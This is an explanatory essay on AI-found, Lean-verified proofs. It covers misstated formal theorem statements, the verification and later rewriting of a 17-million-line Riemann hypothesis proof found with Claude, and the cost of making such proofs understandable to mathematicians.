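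Software can check the proof, but people still have to check that the code states the right theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, the code that accompanies a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proves only a corollary.

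Reading the statement can itself be a lot of work. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains definitions that experts have vetted, but advanced results often need others. The definitions behind one statement of the classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena reported meeting nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The amount of work depends on how many of the needed definitions Mathlib lacks, not on the length of the proof.

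The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, was already stated in Mathlib, so its proof was easy to verify in one respect. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. Volunteers had compiled the code, compared its statement with Mathlib's and run several independent checkers. One checker took under 28 minutes to check the whole proof, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

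Nobody could follow the AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that something that gives people no understanding isn't a proof. On their definition, a proof has to be readable, so it makes little sense to ask what readability costs. But someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true already has the answer.

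A very long result can still be understandable. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that it follows an exposition from 1995. Mathematicians can read that exposition instead to understand the argument.

### From checked to understood

The first attempts to make the Riemann proof readable tried to shorten it. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news report, says that automatic removal of unused code could cut only about 8%, and that the result never compiled. Volunteers removed about a fifth. Researchers at Anthropic then rewrote the proof with Claude and published two much shorter editions five days after the original. These are the lengths, including comments and blank lines, from Jay and from Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*:

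| Version | Date | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 November | 17.5 million |
| Trimmed by volunteers | 26 November | 13.7 million |
| Rewritten, readable edition | 25 November | 478,000 |
| Rewritten, compact edition | 25 November | 113,000 |
| Readable edition after further work | 27 November | 480,000 |

The edition meant for people is about four times as long as the compact one, partly because it contains explanations. Line count is therefore a poor guide to readability here, just as the number of rules or leaves is for other models. The compact edition did reduce the computation needed for checking. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new version takes one or two hours on an ordinary one.

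After the rewrite, contributors merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the number of definitions and lemmas behind the final theorem fell by only 1.5%. Dehaye, a mathematician who was working on a shorter version, thinks further progress needs a bigger mathematical step. Two days of slow progress is too little to show that contributors had reached a limit.

Explaining the argument in ordinary mathematical language has gone more slowly. Within a day of the release, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) had divided the proof into 14 components and located the difficulty in one estimate. By 22 November, Rubinstein had also written a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from 13 others but proves none of those 13 outright. A reader can follow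 the argument from those 13 to the conclusion but has to trust the Lean code for the hardest part.

Estimates of how much remains vary widely. Jay suggests that the compact edition corresponds to a written proof of under 1,300 pages, based on Alpöge's statement that the original would fill more than 250,000. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called that number a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages, which would lower Jay's estimate to about 310. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

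Making a readable version may take little extra work when the result is less difficult. theHigherGeometer (2026) relays a comment that most of OpenAI's October papers were hard to read even for experts, but that Claude wrote a clearer version of one on request. This is one reader's experience, and the commenter doesn't say whether anyone checked that the new version was still correct. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better exposition in future releases. At Axiom, a start-up whose system writes Lean proofs, human mathematicians still write the explanations, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

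When people explain the proofs, the explanation may already cost more than finding the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Paying a mathematician to spend two weeks explaining one would usually cost more, and the difference will grow if computing keeps getting cheaper and mathematicians' pay doesn't fall.

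These cases can't show how the work of explaining a proof grows with the difficulty of the theorem. The rewritten October paper and the Riemann proof are only two data points, and they differ in length, subject and the number of people working on them. A proper test would give machine-checked proofs of increasing difficulty to similar groups of mathematicians with the same AI tools, and record how long each group took before it could explain the argument and find errors planted in it.
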